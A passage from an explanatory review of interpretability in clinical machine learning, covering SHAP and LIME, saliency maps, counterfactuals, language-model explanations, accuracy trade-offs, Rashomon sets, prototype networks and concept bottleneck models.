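Shapley explanations also depend on the scale of the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of the same model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision. They found that the most important feature could differ between scales, and that the same feature could count for the outcome on one scale and against it on another. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that randomly sampling groups of features and background patients can also change the explanation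 from one run to the next.

### A feature list for one patient

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied both methods to the same patient. They trained a random forest on 1,189 public records to recognize heart disease from 11 features. They did this as a demonstration for clinical researchers and did not test the forest on new patients.

The SHAP display is a chart of coloured bars, red for features that raise the risk and blue for those that lower it. For "Patient 22", the bars add up to a predicted risk 19 percentage points below average. LIME produced a similar-looking chart of its top five features. These are the main entries, in percentage points:

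| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chest pain | −15 | −2 |
| Slope of a segment of the exercise heart tracing | +14 | +19 |
| No chest pain during exercise | not among the largest | −13 |

A doctor who saw the SHAP chart would think the type of chest pain was the main reason for the low estimate, while one who saw the LIME chart would think it was the absence of pain during exercise. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise looking more closely at features on which methods disagree, but a doctor whose software shows only one chart would not know that they disagree.

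### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image raised the score for a particular finding. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The program calculates the gradient for every pixel and highlights the pixels where it is largest. These maps are detailed, but they may barely differ from one finding to another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "cat" and "dog" maps look almost the same.

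Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on a later stage of the network. An image-reading network typically passes the picture through layers of pattern detectors. In the last of these layers, each detector produces a coarse grid showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives detector k a weight, αₖ, which is the average gradient of the score over that detector's grid. It then computes

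map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the grid of detector k.

Suppose two detectors have weights of 0.5 and −0.4 for pneumonia. In one cell of the grid, their patterns have strengths of 3 and 2, so the cell gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and shows up on the map. In another cell, the strengths are 1 and 2, which gives −0.3, and Grad-CAM replaces this with zero. A healthy-looking area that lowered the pneumonia score would therefore look the same on the map as an area that made no difference.

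A radiologist would typically see the original chest X-ray with a red or yellow patch over, say, the lower right lung, fading to blue elsewhere. The patch looks smooth because the program has enlarged a small grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. If that grid were spread over a standard 35 × 43 cm X-ray, each cell would cover about 2.5 × 3 cm, which is larger than many of the nodules radiologists look for.

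The user chooses which finding to map, which layer of the network to use and the colour scale. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers were worse at distinguishing between classes of object. None of these settings identifies what the network detected. Cinà and colleagues concede that when a map highlights a kidney, the reader can't know whether the network recognized a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

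### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the patient's data that would have changed the result. Suppose again that the hospital flags patients whose risk is above 20%. Under model A, a patient with both fever and confusion would not be flagged if she had only one of them, because her risk would be 10%. Under model B, her risk with only one would still be 25%, so she would need to have neither to avoid being flagged. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two models, for which SHAP gave identical lists, but they don't show how much each feature contributed.

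Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the change by searching for a new set of values, x′, that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is a penalty for missing the target prediction y′, and the second is the distance between the patient's real data x and the altered data. The program raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. If glucose typically varies by 20 units and body mass index by 4, a 30-unit change in glucose adds 1.5 to the distance and an 8-unit change in body mass index adds 2, so the search would select the change in glucose.

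They tried this on a small neural network that predicted diabetes in women of Pima (Native American) heritage. For one woman, the explanation was that her score would have been 0.51, close to the target of 0.5, if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. For another, both glucose and insulin had to change.

The user chooses the target, the measure of distance and which features may change. Poor choices lead to absurd advice. In a test on law students' grades, where race was coded as 0 or 1, the search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race. Wachter and colleagues then allowed only 0 and 1. In medicine, a developer would also want to prevent the search from lowering a patient's age.

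Several changes to the inputs may alter a prediction equally well, and Wachter and colleagues suggest showing more than one of these counterfactuals. They also warn that a feature missing from a counterfactual may still have affected the prediction.

### The model and the disease

These methods all describe how a prediction depends on the data entered into the model. Readers can mistake the reported dependence for a cause, as they can with a term in an interpretable model. Cinà and colleagues accept that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model does.

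Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate SHAP with a patient whose blood pressure accounts for 4 percentage points of her 15% predicted risk. Lowering her blood pressure with a drug would not necessarily reduce the risk to 11%, because the model was trained on people who happened to have different blood pressures and may have differed in many other ways. The 4 points could reflect one of those other differences, even one that nobody measured.

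Readers are more likely to make this mistake with counterfactuals than with the other methods, because counterfactuals are worded like advice. The search for a counterfactual can lower a woman's insulin while leaving her weight and glucose unchanged, which might not happen in her body. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal relationships, since few developers could model them accurately. They thought counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might help doctors choose a treatment, but they meant their own to help people understand and challenge a decision.

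### Written reasons from language models

A doctor can also ask a large language model for a risk estimate and an explanation of it. The reply is easier to read than a chart, and it can refer to guidelines or the patient's history. The doctor chooses how to word the request and whether the explanation comes before or after the estimate.

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. When it writes a reason after its answer, it generates more text based on what it learned from human writing about which reasons usually accompany such answers, without looking up a record of the calculations that led to the answer. The reason may match those calculations, but the procedure does not guarantee this. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the answer because they are part of the text it continues. Even then, other details in the patient's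 record can affect the answer without appearing in the reasons.

Someone who doubts a language model's written reasons can instead fit a surrogate to its answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked three language models, all since superseded, to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients from their age, sex, race and blood creatinine. They then fitted a regression to the answers. With the other features equal, GPT-4's estimates were about 15% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were about 23% higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro's differed by less than 1%. Doctors once used a formula that raised estimates for Black patients by 16%, an adjustment that medical societies have since rejected.

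A written explanation that mentioned only creatinine and age would have sounded correct to most doctors but omitted the effect of race. Han and colleagues' figures are averages over invented patients, so they don't show how much race affected the estimate for any one person. A doctor could check that by entering the same patient twice, changing only the race, and ideally repeating the comparison several times, because the models gave varying answers even to the same question.

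## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy on patient records?

Many researchers assume that a hospital must give up some accuracy to get a model that people can read. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that boosted trees, random forests and neural networks tend to predict best but are hard to read, while logistic regression and single decision trees are readable but often clearly less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman had already called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma" in 2001, and he gave medical data as an example where simple models lose accuracy.

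The pneumonia project of the mid-1990s had already given up some accuracy for an interpretable model. On one of its datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. On the dataset that Caruana's team later reused, the difference was about 0.02. The project's researchers accepted the loss because they could read and correct the logistic regression.

### Rudin's reply

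Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns, such as age or blood pressure, make sense on their own. She argues that if analysts prepare such data well, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

She also criticizes the evidence for the trade-off. A chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. She also thinks it would be unfair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. The difference would mostly reflect the age of the tree algorithm, since newer programs can find much better trees.

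Rudin also argues that readable models can raise accuracy, because they help people find mistakes in the data. She bases this on her work for New York City's power grid, where her team predicted manhole fires and explosions from typed repair tickets and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and redefine the problem. These changes improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were short and used meaningful features.

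That was a single project outside medicine. The gap in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve shows how the same thing could happen in a hospital, but a developer might also find such errors by examining explanations of a black box, as Cinà and colleagues claim developers do. Ordinary accuracy comparisons can't settle the question because they give every algorithm the same data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a viewpoint article, partly supports Rudin by arguing that better data will probably improve clinical prediction more than greater model complexity will. Unlike Rudin, it doesn't favour one kind of model, since results depend on the size and quality of each dataset.

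### Comparisons up to 2019

Caruana's team compared five methods on their two hospital problems. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Readmission within 30 days | Death from pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 | 0.8432 |
| GAM | 0.7795 | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.7833 | 0.8576 |
| Random forests | 0.7671 | 0.8460 |
| Boosted trees | 0.7835 | 0.8493 |

For predicting readmission, logistic regression scored 0.03 lower than boosted trees. A generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces logistic regression's straight lines with curves, recovered most of that loss, and adding pairs of features recovered nearly all the rest. The loss in accuracy therefore came from the straight lines, which a readable model doesn't need. However, the readmission model is so long that a doctor can read it for only one patient at a time.

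The GA2M's lead on pneumonia is uncertain. At the overall death rate, about 470 of the 4,352 patients in the test group would have died, so a difference of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance. Members of the team had helped develop the GA2M, and researchers may put more effort into their own method than into the ones they compare it with.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, looked at 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning. They excluded studies of images, collected 282 pairs of AUCs, and checked each pair for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different features. Studies often chose features or settings using all the patients, including those in the test group. A flexible model can then fit chance patterns in the test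 data and appear more accurate than it is.

They compared the AUCs on the log-odds scale, because an AUC cannot exceed 1. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher on average, enough to raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, that interval would correspond to an AUC between 0.77 and 0.83 for machine learning. The fairer comparisons therefore showed no evidence that machine learning was more accurate, but they do not rule out a modest advantage.

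The review is also an imperfect test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy. The most common machine-learning method was the single classification tree, which people can often read, and it did worse than the others. Only seven studies checked whether any feature needed a nonlinear term in the logistic regression, so many of the regressions may have been too simple. The typical study had 1,250 patients. Christodoulou and colleagues mention research suggesting that machine learning needs more data than logistic regression, so black boxes could do better on larger datasets.

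Results for single conditions are also mixed. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The mean AUC was 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine-learning models. The machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, probably because many of those models used small samples. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression slightly outperformed the more complex models. But *A comparison and analysis of explainable clinical decision making*, a thesis on intensive-care patients, reports that black-box models performed better overall.

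### Recent evidence of a cost

The fall-risk study at Johns Hopkins found a clearer gap. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues compared their reweighted score with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. With the 18 items that nurses already recorded, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.93, against 0.90 for the new score and 0.86 for the old one. The new score, which is readable, therefore achieved more than half of XGBoost's improvement over the old one. With 22 extra facts from patients' records, XGBoost reached 0.94 and the new score 0.91.

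Some of the gap may exist because the new score could only add points together. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues give no results for a less restricted interpretable model, such as a GA2M, which could have included interactions between pairs of items.

It is also unclear whether XGBoost was better at predicting falls, because the outcome was mostly whether staff had given a patient many preventive measures. When the researchers varied the cutoff for "many" from four measures to eight, the item "requires assistance" accounted for between 11% and 35% of XGBoost's total feature importance. In the readable score, no item's share moved by more than about 3 percentage points. The two models' shares are calculated differently and aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that XGBoost depended more on how the researchers had defined risk.

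Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report an average AUC of 0.917 for four black boxes, 0.900 for a GAM and 0.883 for a linear model. Only three of the eight public datasets behind these averages are medical. They cover breast cancer (699 patients), diabetes (768) and heart disease (270). The other five are about spam, speech sounds, the breakdown of chemicals, and red and white wine.

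Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference between the GAM and the black boxes to interactions, meaning features that matter in combination. Their GAM had no paired terms, so a GA2M might have closed part of the gap. An explanation that gives each feature a separate effect can't convey interactions either. When they built a predictor from SHAP values alone, it scored 0.895, slightly below the GAM. If they are right about the cause, a hospital that chose the black box for its extra 0.017 would get an explanation that leaves out the source of the extra accuracy.

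### Heart transplants

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger medical comparison in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, predicting which of 50,356 American heart-transplant recipients would die within a year. They trained the models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, chose the settings on those from 2017 to 2019, and tested on those from 2020 to 2022.

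No model predicted these deaths well. The five initial models (a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and a published clinical score) had AUCs between 0.619 and 0.646. Among the interpretable models, an explainable boosting machine scored 0.647 and a GAM 0.645, so using either one did not appear to reduce accuracy. A neural additive model, which uses a small neural network to fit each curve, scored 0.615, lower than all five initial models.

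The team mainly wanted to turn existing models into nomograms, which are charts that convert each value into points. Their method takes the shape of each effect from the original model, including the joint effects of pairs of variables, and then uses the actual deaths to choose which effects to keep and how to weight them. They required each nomogram to keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUC exceeded 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. If the original's AUC was 0.646, the nomogram had to reach about 0.631. All five nomograms met this requirement, with between 9 and 30 terms each.

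On these data, making the models readable did not reduce accuracy, but shortening them sometimes did. When Pigot and colleagues cut the five nomograms to between 5 and 11 terms, none passed, and only two did after they redrew the curves. One that failed, an 8-term chart made from the random forest, scored 0.023 lower than the explainable boosting machine.

### Tabular foundation models

Newer black-box models include *tabular foundation models*, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many different tables. Some need no further training at a hospital. Staff enter a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patient's data, and the network predicts the new patient's outcome. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) explains that these models are attractive in medicine because researchers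 often have few patients with a recorded outcome.

On general data, these networks now outperform boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they typically classify 2 to 4 percentage points more cases correctly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost (confidence interval for the difference: 0.010 to 0.047).

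Results on medical data depend on the dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, a recent tabular foundation model, with XGBoost. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but both differences were smaller than the reported variation in the scores. It scored lower on two large databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

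XGBoost is also a black box, so these results don't show how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose. If foundation models turn out to be more accurate than boosted trees on small medical datasets, an interpretable model that only matches boosted trees will no longer match the most accurate models.

Some researchers are trying to make the networks easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last stage of the network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. The resulting model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets, which they did not choose for their medical content. With such a model, a doctor could see which past patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar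 to the current patient, because the earlier stages remain opaque.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* is the group of models that come close to the best one:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}.

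Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. If θ is small, both breast-lesion scores that FasterRisk produced would still belong to such a set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose the best model has a risk curve for age with dozens of small bumps. If the set is large, the bumps can move or shrink without adding much error. Eventually, one of the altered curves has no bumps, or only five steps, and is still in the set. The argument works only if simple curves can approximate the complicated ones.

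*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) connects large Rashomon sets (sets of models that predict about equally well) with noise, meaning outcomes that the features do not fully determine. Suppose 100 pneumonia patients have identical records and ten of them die. No model can distinguish those ten from the other 90. A complex model trained on real records can still fit chance patterns in who died, but it does worse on new patients. The analyst sees the poor test results and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are about equally good, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will be accurate enough.

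Analysts can roughly estimate the set's size before they search for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform alike, the set is probably large. The five methods in Caruana's pneumonia table scored within 0.015 of each other, and one of the readable ones performed best.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this theory to answer Breiman. She thinks he saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because he counted only linear models and the decision trees of his day as simple. She also counts GAMs and carefully optimized trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She accepts that the argument is weaker where there is little noise. In image recognition, for example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complex networks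 do far better.

The fall-risk data may be an example of patient records with little noise, because Ganjkhanloo and colleagues left out about 12,900 hospital stays that were neither clearly high-risk nor clearly low-risk. This removed many of the ambiguous cases and may have increased XGBoost's advantage. Rudin also claims that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. TabPFN's average lead of 0.026 across 49 datasets makes that claim harder to defend, although some of those datasets may contain little noise.

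Even where a simple, accurate model exists, a developer still has to find it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability generally returns when a developer chooses a black box first and then fits a simple model to its predictions. The simple model then has to match one complicated function, when many others would have predicted the patients' outcomes equally well.

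The theory doesn't identify the best model for patients either. A Rashomon set can contain two models with almost the same accuracy, one that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma and another that ignores asthma. Two models in the set can also give the same patient quite different risks, as the breast-lesion scores did.

### What a gap means for patients

To find out how many patients a model will miss, a hospital needs more than the AUC. It has to choose a cut-off and look at two other figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom it doesn't flag.

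Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients will deteriorate, and a black box and an interpretable model both have a specificity of 90%. Each raises 950 false alarms among the other 9,500 patients. If the black box has a sensitivity of 70% and the interpretable model 67%, the black box finds 350 of the 500 patients and the interpretable model finds 335, 15 fewer.

A gap of that size can come from a small difference in AUC. In the pneumonia table, logistic regression scored 0.843 and the GA2M 0.858. If the risk scores followed bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the outcome, those AUCs would give sensitivities of about 56% and 59% at a specificity of 90%. Logistic regression would then miss about 17 more of the 500 than the GA2M. Real scores can be distributed differently, so a developer should count the missed cases at the cut-off the hospital plans to use.

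Missed cases also have to be weighed against false alarms. Pigot's team did this with *net benefit*,

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of correct warnings, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients, and t is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% is in effect willing to treat nine patients unnecessarily in order to treat one who needs it. At that threshold, 15 missed cases count as much as 135 false alarms. The interpretable model in the example would be just as useful as the black box if it raised 815 false alarms instead of 950. In the transplant study, the nomograms and the models they came from had similar net benefits at thresholds from 5% to 20%.

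These calculations leave out the errors that worried the pneumonia researchers. A black box might find 15 more cases in a test and still dangerously underestimate the risk for a group like the asthmatics. The hospital knows how many extra cases the model found, but usually not how large the underestimate is. Rudin sees a use for black boxes during development, to establish how much accuracy is possible. A developer who trains both kinds of model at least knows how much less accurate the interpretable one is.

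### Calibration and new hospitals

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the outcome happens, so that about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. AUC does not measure this. Doubling every risk predicted by a calibrated model would leave the patients in the same order and the AUC unchanged, but a hospital that admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would then admit people whose real risk was 8%.

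Christodoulou and colleagues found that 56 of their 71 studies did not address calibration. The few later results don't clearly favour interpretable or black-box models. In the transplant study, conversion to a nomogram generally preserved calibration and sometimes improved it. On general data, *TabTune* reports calibration errors below 0.05 for TabPFN and often above 0.08 for boosted trees, so the newest black boxes may be better calibrated than the older ones. If a model's predicted risks are all too high or too low by a similar amount, developers can correct them by rescaling the output, whether or not the model is interpretable.

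Performance at a new hospital is harder to judge from these comparisons. Only seven of the 71 studies used any form of external validation, and most of those tested on patients from a later period. Two models can be equally accurate at the original hospital but differ at a new one, for instance because one relies on a laboratory test that the new hospital orders less often. If a model is interpretable, the hospital can at least check which tests it relies on before adopting it.

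In the transplant study, heart recipients were sicker after the United States revised its allocation rules in 2018. The share who had been in intensive care before the transplant was 29.5% in the training years and 55.1% in the test years. The GAM and the explainable boosting machine still performed about as well as the black-box models. However, all the patients came from the same national registry, so the models have not been tested in a different health system.

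Every model that Pigot and colleagues tested, interpretable or not, ranked risk less accurately among Black recipients than among White recipients, with an AUC 0.030 to 0.069 lower. Because the difference appeared in every model, they suspect that it comes from the available features and the patients in the registry.

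## Can models that read medical images be interpretable?

A doctor can judge whether the curve for blood pressure in an additive model makes sense, because blood pressure has a medical meaning on its own. A developer could also fit a curve to every pixel of a mammogram, but no radiologist could say whether those curves were right, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If the patient stands two centimetres further to the left, the pixel that showed the edge of a tumour shows healthy tissue instead. Heart monitor data has the same problem, because the voltage at one instant means nothing without the voltages around it.

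Rudin's claim about accuracy does not extend to medical images. Developers of interpretable image models usually keep a neural network for the first step, which turns pixels into larger parts, and constrain the later steps. The parts can be patches of example images, named findings such as a bone spur, or short waveforms. The model learns these parts from data, so a reader has to check both what they represent and how the model combines them.

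### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training set. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such network, ProtoPNet, and reported comparable accuracy to a similar network without this matching step. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the network identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble stored patches from photographs of that species.

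Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms. Their model, IAIA-BL, examines a lump that a radiologist has already found and scores its edge, or *margin*, for each of three types: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) and spiculated (having thin spikes, which suggest cancer). It then estimates the risk of cancer from those three scores alone.

A standard image network, VGG-16, first converts the picture into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each described by 512 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, copied from one cell of a training image, so the software can display the patch it came from. The model calculates the squared distance d between the prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity,

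s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A closer match gives a higher s. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities, whereas ProtoPNet used only the highest.

The final model has 11 prototypes. Suppose that in an invented image, all the prototypes of one type match equally well:

| Type of prototype | Distance d | Similarity s | Number of prototypes | Total similarity |
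|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 0.05 | 3.0 | 4 | 12.0 |
| Indistinct | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Circumscribed | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |

To score a margin type, the model multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. Training starts with a weight of 1 for prototypes of that type and −1 for the others, then adjusts them. With the starting weights, the spiculated score is 12.0 − 3.3 − 1.6 = 7.1. The indistinct score is −10.3 and the circumscribed score −13.7, so the model classifies the margin as spiculated. Barnett and colleagues' formula for cancer is

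malignancy score = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed,

which gives 42.6 + 103.0 + 219.2 = 364.8. The model subtracts 155, divides by 100 and treats the result, about 2.1, as log-odds, which means a risk of 89%. A radiologist who thinks that one of the four spiculated matches is really a blood vessel can take out its 3.0, and the risk falls to 76%. Neither figure would change the patient's care, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any lump with a risk above 2%. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the reasoning is more useful to a radiologist than the risk itself.

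### What the radiologists' annotations added

Barnett and colleagues first tried plain ProtoPNet. It did well on validation images but relied on parts of the image that were medically irrelevant to the margin. A radiologist then took 30 images and marked exactly where the margin showed its type. During training, the program penalized a prototype for matching anything outside those marks or anything in an image of another type. For images without detailed marks, it penalized matches outside the lump.

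The team then checked which 5% of the image area each prototype matched most strongly. For IAIA-BL, 94% of that area lay on the lump, compared with 51% for plain ProtoPNet. Saliency maps of a black-box VGG-16 network placed about half of the area on the lump, although errors in the maps may explain part of that result. The annotations therefore moved IAIA-BL's matches onto the lump, but only 41% of the matching area lay on the stretch of margin that the radiologist had marked, against 24% for ProtoPNet.

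On 78 test images, IAIA-BL classified margins with an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.947 for VGG-16 and 0.911 for ProtoPNet. Its agreement with the radiologist who labelled the margins was also higher than the usual agreement between radiologists. That comparison favours the model, because it was trained on the same radiologist's labels.

In predicting cancer, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, the black-box model VGG-16 had 0.87, and radiologists' estimates had 0.91. The confidence interval for IAIA-BL is 0.74 to 0.94, so the test is too small to show whether the 0.03 gap between the models is real. If it is, VGG-16 may have gained its advantage by inferring the patient's age from breast density. Barnett and colleagues treat this as confounding, but they also say that adding age might improve their own model. Restricting a model to the margin can exclude useful medical information as well as misleading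 information.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of findings that people have named in advance, then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here x is the image, g is the network that predicts the findings, and f turns the findings into the diagnosis ŷ. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3.

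The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for a black-box model, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy. Knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists assign the grade using the same findings as the bottleneck models. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the black-box model.

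If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that finding, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's findings with the recorded ones. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinicians took part, so the simulation measured how much correct changes can help but not how often a busy radiologist would make them.

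Corrections can also fail. Developers can train g and f separately, or train them together and set how much accurate findings count relative to an accurate grade. When Koh's team gave the findings very little weight, the model's predicted findings matched the real ones less closely, and correcting them increased the error slightly. In most of the knee models, f was a small neural network, so a radiologist could change a finding and see the new grade but could not read the calculation behind it. Replacing f with a simple weighted sum made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

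They also tried to recover the findings from the trained black box by fitting a simple model to its internal numbers. The typical error per finding was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even when findings recovered this way are accurate, a radiologist can't correct the black box's prediction by changing them.

### The cost of labelling findings

Radiologists have to label the findings in the training images, which takes time but can reduce the number of images a developer needs. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the black box trained on all of it.

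Getting labels from written reports takes less work. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used lists of phrases that radiologists had compiled to extract labels for 11 findings from the reports on 40,083 chest X-rays. A radiologist then specified which diseases can cause which findings.

Suppose pneumonia causes cloudy areas on 60% of X-rays, heart failure does so on 30%, and other causes do so on 10%. A patient with both diseases has no cloudy areas only if all three causes fail to produce them, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%. The chance of cloudy areas is therefore about 75%. The model calculates such probabilities for every combination of diseases and uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely diseases from the findings.

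This model had an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.683 for a black box based on the same image network. The gap is weak evidence that interpretable models read X-rays better. Rafferty and colleagues took the findings and diagnoses from the same reports, but trained the interpretable model on the findings and the black box only on the diagnoses. The black box was also a fairly old type of network, and its score was low.

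### Similar to whom?

A radiologist who sees two patches side by side will look for a feature they share, such as spikes. The network instead compares lists of 512 numbers, which may be close because the patches have similar brightness or background texture. Those numbers also depend on a larger area than the displayed patch. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes after training, which adds a post-hoc explanation to an interpretable model.

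The prototypes can also repeat each other, so a list of five nearly identical patches looks like five pieces of evidence when it may be only one. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) find that prototypes usually do repeat each other, and try to make them more distinct by clustering the network's descriptions of patches.

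The mammography project gives some support to both sides. Plain ProtoPNet displayed its prototypes and still relied on irrelevant areas. But the display also let developers see the problem and remove unsuitable prototypes. Removing 4 of IAIA-BL's 15 prototypes lowered its AUC for margins by 0.004. However, the team's measure of where the matches lie can't establish what produced them, because a match on the right part of the margin might still depend on something other than the spikes.

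### Hidden information in the findings

Concept bottleneck models have a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a model scores fluid around the lung from 0 to 1, and gives 0.91 to patients X-rayed in bed and 0.95 to those who could stand. A doctor would read both scores as "fluid present". The second stage of the model could use the difference to identify the patients X-rayed in bed, who are more likely to be seriously ill.

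*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis y, c is the set of yes-or-no findings, and ĉ is the set of scores. In the example, "fluid present" leaves a certain amount of uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the exact score removes some of it. The amount it removes is the leakage.

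Accuracy tests do not reveal leakage, because it doesn't make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to predict that the person is male. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also interferes with corrections. If the doctor in the example changes 0.91 to 0, she removes the finding and, unknowingly, the information that the patient was in bed.

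One remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no findings to the second stage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this weakens leakage but does not eliminate it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that training the findings stage first, without reference to the diagnosis, does not reliably prevent leakage either, because the second stage can still learn to use whatever the scores contain. Developers can instead train the second stage on the true findings, so that it cannot learn from hidden information. On the knee X-rays, this increased the typical error only from 0.418 to 0.435, still no worse than the black box.

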